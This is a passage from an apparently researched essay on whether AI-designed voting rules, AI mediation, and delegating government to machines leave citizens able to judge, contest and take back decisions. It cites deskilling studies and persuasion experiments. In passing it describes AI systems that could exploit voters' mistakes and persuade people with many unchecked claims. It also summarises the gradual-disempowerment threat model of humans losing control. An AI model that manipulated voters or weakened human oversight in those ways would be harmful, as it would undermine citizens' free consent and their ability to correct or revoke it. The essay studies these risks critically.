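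The players kept the final vote, and they were better informed than most electorates because they had tried each system for ten rounds before choosing, which voters can't do with tax systems. The machine designed the rule in place of people, but the result depended only on what each player had and contributed, so people could read it off a chart. The researchers set the machine's aim, which was to win votes, the skill of Plato's beast-keeper. A system with this aim could learn to exploit voters' mistakes as readily as to serve their interests. In the game, players received real payments and could see how much they had earned, which limited that danger.

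The players also did not discuss what would be fair or propose a rule of their own. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour majorities over minorities, and they deny that it supports "AI government". They want elected people to decide whether to adopt a machine's design.

### The Habermas Machine

Four of the same researchers later helped build a system for the discussion before a vote. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people who reason together under fair conditions can reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

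Each participant first spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. One language model then drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the top drafts. The participants rank these, and each writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write new drafts, which the participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the top-ranked first draft and the top-ranked revision. One question takes about 15 minutes.

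The counting method matters because many drafts are nearly the same. Suppose two members of a group prefer statement A and three prefer statement B, which the system has written in three slightly different versions. If everyone voted for one favourite, each version of B might get one vote and A would win with two. If everyone ranked all the drafts instead, every version of B would beat A by three votes to two.

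To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and had one member of each act as mediator. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Neither the human mediators nor the machine had a round of critiques in this comparison. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not measurably fairer as summaries or better at including the minority's view. The 56% to 44% advantage is modest, and a later essay on the system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, puts more weight on speed, since the machine takes seconds and a human mediator takes minutes.

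Groups preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time, and in a separate test they ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions made without them. Members' views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people simply read one another's opinions. This shift supports the objection to Hidalgo's agents, because an agent based only on people's earlier views would have voted wrongly for some of them. However, the shift was mostly towards the majority's position, and agreement does not prove that the majority was right.

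Citizens keep much more of the decision here than with an agent on autopilot. They have to form an opinion before they see the machine's draft and then say what is wrong with it, which requires them to use their own judgment. They hand over the wording, and with it some control over what the group considers. The predicted rankings work like a small version of Hidalgo's agents, and if the model wrongly predicts that people would dislike a draft, the group never sees it. The later essay warns that such a model may be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English, whose preferences would then count for less even though nobody had decided that they should.

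The participants also never talk to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. A shared statement can show five people what they agree on, but they may learn more from having to answer someone upset by their opinion.

### Trials closer to real decisions

Tessler and colleagues repeated their experiment with a virtual citizens' assembly of people recruited to match the British population, and found similar results. The assembly had no power to decide anything, so its members had less reason to bluff, organise or hold out than they would if money or rights depended on the statement. If the statement decided whether to build a new airport, for example, an opponent might write an extreme opinion to pull the draft towards his side.

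Simpler tools have been used in real politics for longer. Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to consult the public about rules for Uber. People on Polis write short statements and vote on each other's. Software then groups the voters by opinion and picks out statements that appeal across the groups. Citizens write all the statements themselves, but they cannot develop an argument together.

Software can also be limited to counting votes, as in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents voted on how to spend public money. Suppose 100 residents have €100,000 to spend on projects of €10,000 each. Sixty live in the north and support ten projects there, and forty live in the south and support ten others. If the city funds the most popular projects first, all the money goes to the north. If each voter instead gets an equal €1,000 share to spend on projects they support, the north gets six projects and the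 south gets four. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports that fairer voting methods of this kind have produced more winning projects and represented more voters. Residents do all the judging of projects, and the city only has to choose the counting rule, which it can explain in a paragraph.

### Accepting a lost vote

Some people will lose a vote however well everyone discusses the question. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the result "losers' consent", and a democracy without it has to rely on force. In an experiment with 181 American online workers, Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could strengthen this consent. The experiment used three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and strong priority for domestic workers.

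An AI interviewed about half of the participants for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a chart that placed other people by their predicted support for each proposal. They had to open the profiles of three people with different views and could hear those people describe their experiences in their own voices. Everyone who had not already voted then did so, and all participants learned that the decision had gone against them.

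People who saw the chart trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations among those who had not been through the interview, a large effect. They also understood the decision better and thought more highly of their opponents' reasoning. Their willingness to comply rose by about half as much, and the evidence for that was weaker. Among those who had done the interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. The interview made people feel heard, but it also seems to have made losing harder to accept, perhaps because people who have explained themselves for 45 minutes expect that to affect the decision.

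Hearing other participants' views did not measurably change anyone's position on the policies, so an agent that knew their earlier opinions would have represented them well here. Participants benefited from knowing who had disagreed and why. They kept their vote, and the chart helped them judge the result without telling them what to think. But one complained that "because the majority of people supported this" was not a reason, and others asked for a chance to revise the proposals.

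No group had actually taken the decisions in the experiment. The researchers made every participant lose. They used genuine recordings but selected the people on the chart so that average support matched the announced result. One participant rightly suspected that the percentages were not real, but felt reassured on hearing their own recording among the profiles. A government could use the same method to win acceptance for a rigged vote, even if every recording were genuine. To rule this out, it would have to publish the full count and let independent auditors check how the software chose which voices people heard.

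## Whether relying on machines makes citizens dependent, 2013 to 2026

An auditor can expose a rigged vote, but this achieves little unless citizens care about the result and can understand the findings. Many critics of machine government expect people to lose that interest and ability once they stop making decisions. Evgeny Morozov gave this fear its best-known image in *The Real Privacy Problem* (MIT Technology Review, 2013), an essay about governments and companies collecting data on almost everything people do. He called the result "invisible barbed wire" around people's intellectual and social lives.

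Morozov was thinking of systems that steer people rather than command them. A phone might warn its owner that she is about to do something unhealthy without telling her why, and if she loses weight she will probably be glad. People supply the data willingly because each service offers them something they want. A government that can steer people like this no longer has to persuade them or explain itself. Morozov feared that "we gradually lose our capacity to reason and debate" and no longer understand why things happen to us. People don't notice the constraint because they feel free to go anywhere. He took much of this argument from Spiros Simitis, a German data protection commissioner, who warned in 1985 that automated offices would give people only an illusion of taking part.

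Morozov also thought people would stop asking moral questions. A man offered a coupon for sharing his fitness data might wonder whether somebody with three jobs will have to pay more for insurance as a result. Morozov argued that the man would never consider this if an "electronic butler" made such trades for him.

In a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher agreed that people governed this way might become mere "moral patients", who receive benefits but do not shape their own lives, but he was less sure that this happens in practice. People who track their own sleep or diet often say that it gives them more control, so the effect may depend on who uses the data and for what. Morozov expected governments and companies to use such data far more than individuals would.

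Morozov argued from examples and did not measure whether anyone had become worse at reasoning. His claim is easier to test as a series of steps:

1. People who hand decisions to a machine get less practice at making them.
2. Without practice, they lose the skill or never acquire it.
3. Without the skill, they cannot tell when the machine is wrong.
4. They therefore cannot take the decision back, even if the law lets them.

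### Less practice

Much of the evidence that people practise less is self-reported. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of that use. According to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), people with more confidence in the AI thought less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills did more to check and improve it. The survey cannot show whether trust makes people careless or whether people trust AI most with tasks that need little care.

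Records of what people did are better evidence. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses data from a commercial website that teaches mathematics. The data cover 3.2 million interactions over ten years, according to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems a chatbot could solve, and they did worse on later questions they had to answer under supervision.

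Getting less practice does no harm if people keep the skill anyway, or if they no longer need it.

### Lost skill

Several randomised trials have found that people who practise with AI do worse soon afterwards when they have to work without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* summarises a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 secondary-school pupils practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version designed to tutor pupils did less damage.

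Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults fraction problems to solve. Some could ask GPT-5 for help until the researchers removed it, without warning, before the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI users solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone from the start. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved very few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with GPT-5 could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second experiment tested everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap among the 585 people who passed was smaller, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%. The AI users also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

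In the second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mostly asked for answers, and they solved only 65% of the last three problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about as many as people who never had the AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference does not prove that asking for hints is safer, but the finding agrees with the result for the tutoring version of GPT-4. The session took about 15 minutes, too short a time for adults to forget fractions, and participants earned the same however many problems they solved. The gap therefore probably reflects missed practice and lost patience more than lost skill.

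The most widely publicised study is also one of the weakest. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, measured the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connections between brain areas and struggled to quote their own essays. The search-engine group could quote theirs as well as the no-tools group, which counts against the idea that any outside help weakens memory. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which the ChatGPT and no-tools groups swapped conditions. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that it needed about 159 participants, found that it reported one result in opposite directions on different pages, and pointed out that weaker connections do not necessarily mean less thought.

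Doctors are a better comparison for officials because they are experts whose mistakes matter. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics began using AI to spot growths in the bowel in late 2021, but used it only on some days. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, on days when they worked without AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

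| Doctors | Without AI, before they had used it | With AI | Without AI, in the months when they also used it | Without AI, after giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Poland) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| 6 experienced (Norway) | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (Norway) | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points within months. But the clinics also did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors found adenomas less often with the AI than they had before without it, though this difference could be due to chance. If they had only grown used to the AI's help, using it should have made up for the drop in their unaided detection. More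 hurried work or a different mix of patients might explain both falls, although the fall in unaided detection remained when Budzyń and colleagues allowed for patients' age and sex.

The Norwegian doctors did about as well after they stopped using the AI as before they started. But the study included so few doctors that it could have missed a real loss. The margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the skill returns when people have to use it again. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection either. The editorial *Long-term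 learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, but doctors may improve for other reasons over three years.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical research and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting such losses are. The trials with pupils are stronger evidence, and they concern people who never learned the skill. Under government by machine, adults who once argued over budgets might remember how to do it, but their children would never have learned.

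### Checking the machine

Someone who has lost a skill may still notice when a machine fails, as people who can't cook can tell that a meal is burnt. But some of the skills that fade are ones a supervisor needs. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a flight simulator with the automatic systems switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were or recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who usually let their minds wander while the automatic systems flew did worse.

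Doctors also have trouble supervising AI. In studies that Sánchez reviewed, people reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and even doctors who had been trained to understand AI followed bad advice. But in a trial on difficult diagnoses, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 presumably had good advice and ignored much of it, like the bail judges who overrode an algorithm and mostly did worse than it would have. A human check can therefore fail because people trust a machine too much or too little, and telling them to be sceptical helps only when they trust it too much.

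Officials do not necessarily trust a machine more than a person. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The experiment with civil servants came shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made the participants warier. If so, public criticism can keep officials alert, at least for a while.

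Few of these studies measure anything people do as citizens. Most test trained skills, such as finding polyps, or problems with correct answers, such as fractions. Citizens have to judge whether a minister is lying, whether a tax is fair, and whether their neighbours' complaint is reasonable. Nobody has shown that using a chatbot to write essays makes people worse at these judgments. The studies do show that people often learn less when a machine does their work, which makes such a loss more plausible, but research on political participation is more relevant.

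### Whether taking part educates people

Mill thought people learn to judge public questions by helping to decide them, and he gave jury service as an example. In a study published in 2008, the political scientist John Gastil and colleagues tested this by comparing the voting records of about 13,000 American jurors before and after their service. Some jurors decided a case, while others went home early, for instance because of a last-minute guilty plea. Which of these happened was largely a matter of luck, so the study works almost like an experiment. People who had rarely voted became somewhat more likely to vote after deciding a criminal case, but deciding a civil case had no clear effect.

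The effect was only a few percentage points, and turnout is a rough measure of what Mill had in mind, since people can vote regularly while understanding very little. But jurors usually serve for only a few days, so a lasting change gives Mill some support.

Voting alone seems to teach less. Before an election in Quebec in 2007, Peter Loewen, Henry Milner and Bruce Hicks offered students money to answer surveys, but paid some of them only if they also voted. Those who had to vote learned hardly more about politics than the others. They did not have to discuss anything or give reasons for their choice, and one vote was very unlikely to change the result. This counts against Mill's hope that even a vote that decides nothing will make people pay attention.

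Citizens' assemblies are closer to what he wanted. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 randomly selected American voters together for a long weekend to discuss issues such as immigration and health care. Participants in such events usually learn a good deal about the subject, and many change their minds. The researchers surveyed the participants about a year later and found that they had voted differently from a similar group who had not attended. They attribute the difference to a greater interest in politics. The people who agreed to spend a weekend discussing policy may have been unusual, though, and few governments could afford to hold such an event for a whole electorate.

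These results support a narrower version of Mill's premise. People learn something from deciding a real question together when they have to listen to others and the result matters. Residents don't lose this experience when a city uses a program to forecast traffic, but they would lose some of it if a program replaced juries, school boards or public meetings. Most residents, however, never attend any of these.

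### Taking the decision back

The British government was able to drop its exam formula within days in 2020 because it could use the grades teachers had already submitted for every pupil. A city that has let a program award its road contracts for twenty years may have the same legal right to stop, but no officials who know how to compare bids. It could hire and train new ones, but few roads would get built in the meantime. Its citizens would still have the power to take the decision back, but using it would become harder each year they relied on the program.

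In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe another way citizens could lose this power, even without becoming less skilled. They argue that states look after their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes on their work and to serve as soldiers, police and clerks. Rulers have to offer people something to keep them from striking, emigrating or refusing to obey. If machines did most of the work, governments could live on taxes from the companies that own the machines, and could use machines to keep order too. Elections might continue, but citizens would have little leverage if a government ignored the results.

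This can happen without anyone planning it or any machine rebelling, because each ministry and company replaces people when machines are cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind. Kulveit and co-authors add that changes in the economy, the state and culture would reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn more from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and people who rely on AI for news and companionship may be less likely to organise against those laws.

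The argument probably overstates the importance of economic need. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend large sums on them, mainly because they vote and other people care about them. Rights can therefore protect people whose work the state does not need. Kulveit and co-authors could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state does need, and who expect to grow old themselves. No society has yet had to protect its citizens' rights while needing almost none of their work.

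Countries with oil are the nearest thing to a test, because their governments can live on oil money instead of taxes on work. In 2001 Michael Ross found that, among 113 countries, those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some from before they had found oil, and did not find that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is, which suggests that citizens can keep their power if they have strong institutions before the government stops needing their taxes. But Norway still needs people to teach, build and serve in the army, so it tests only part of the argument.

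Someone could also reply that citizens will have capable machines of their own to read budgets, organise protests and warn them about changes in the law. This would help if those machines were about as good as the government's and took instructions only from their users. A citizen whose machine is provided by a company has less protection if that company relies on government contracts.

### Whether consent would be free

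Defenders of government by machine could cite a vote for it as evidence that nobody had been forced to accept it, but the vote would mean less if a machine had persuaded the voters. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

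A woman who changes her mind after hearing good reasons has used her judgment and chosen freely, whoever gave them. So it matters how these systems persuade people. In a study of nearly 77,000 people published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models persuaded mostly by supplying many facts and claims, and that methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A voter who faces twenty claims in ten minutes cannot check them all, and she may be persuaded by the false ones.

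These experiments measured opinions and donations shortly after a conversation that people had agreed to have. In a real campaign, voters can ignore a chatbot, talk to friends and hear the other side, which can use AI too. The results are more worrying where one system has an advantage over its opponents. A government that already relies on an AI system for advice might also let it answer citizens' questions about whether to keep it. This would be a problem even if the system had no goal of staying in power, because officials who like it could decide what it tells people. A fair vote on machine rule would therefore need several independent sources of advice, and probably a ban on campaigning by the system itself.

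Voters would also need another vote later, because a permanent delegation would make the first campaign decisive.

### Doctors, parties and machines

Few people could treat their own pneumonia or check that a bridge is safe, and nobody calls them children for trusting a doctor or an engineer. Most voters also rely on parties to choose policies and learn from newspapers what those policies do. If this dependence is compatible with self-government, it is not obvious why depending on a machine would be different.

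Voters can rely on others and still choose sensibly. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing measures to reform insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia found that people who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like people who had studied them. They could use the industry's position as a guide because they knew it wanted to make money from insurance. It is harder to use a chatbot's advice this way, because few people can say what its makers trained it to favour, and the makers themselves may not be sure.

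Defenders of delegation also argue that it could give people more time for politics. A woman who no longer spends her evenings on forms could go to a council meeting instead. But people with more free time do not always become more politically active. In the early 1930s, researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed, and found that the unemployed residents had far more time but borrowed fewer library books and took less part in politics. Poverty and despair explain much of this, and retired people with good pensions vote in large numbers. People who were comfortable and busy with other things might take part in politics or withdraw from it. A government that wanted them to take part would have to leave them something to decide.

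Deference is acceptable, and does not amount to dependence, if people can check, contest and revoke the decisions others make for them. A patient can check her doctor's advice by getting a second opinion and seeing whether she recovers, contest it by refusing the treatment or making a complaint, and revoke her trust by changing doctors. Voters can do the same with a party, though more slowly. People must be able to do these things in practice as well as in law. A right to appeal is of little use to someone who cannot find out what the decision was based on. The same is true of a right to switch off a system when nobody can do its work.

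A people may become dependent on machines if nobody outside the system can evaluate a budget, but not just because most citizens can't. Most people can't test drinking water either, but they are safe enough if several laboratories can and at least one of them has no reason to lie. It would therefore be riskier for every ministry, newspaper and opposition party to rely on the same model than for millions of citizens to rely on different ones.

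A country can keep the skills it needs without giving up machines. Airlines already make pilots practise in simulators for failures that may never happen. A city could have its officials award one road contract in ten by hand, without seeing the program's ranking, and then publish both results. This would take some time and might lead to a few worse roads. But the city would regularly find out how good the program was, and it would have people who could take over if the program stopped working or the council voted to end it.
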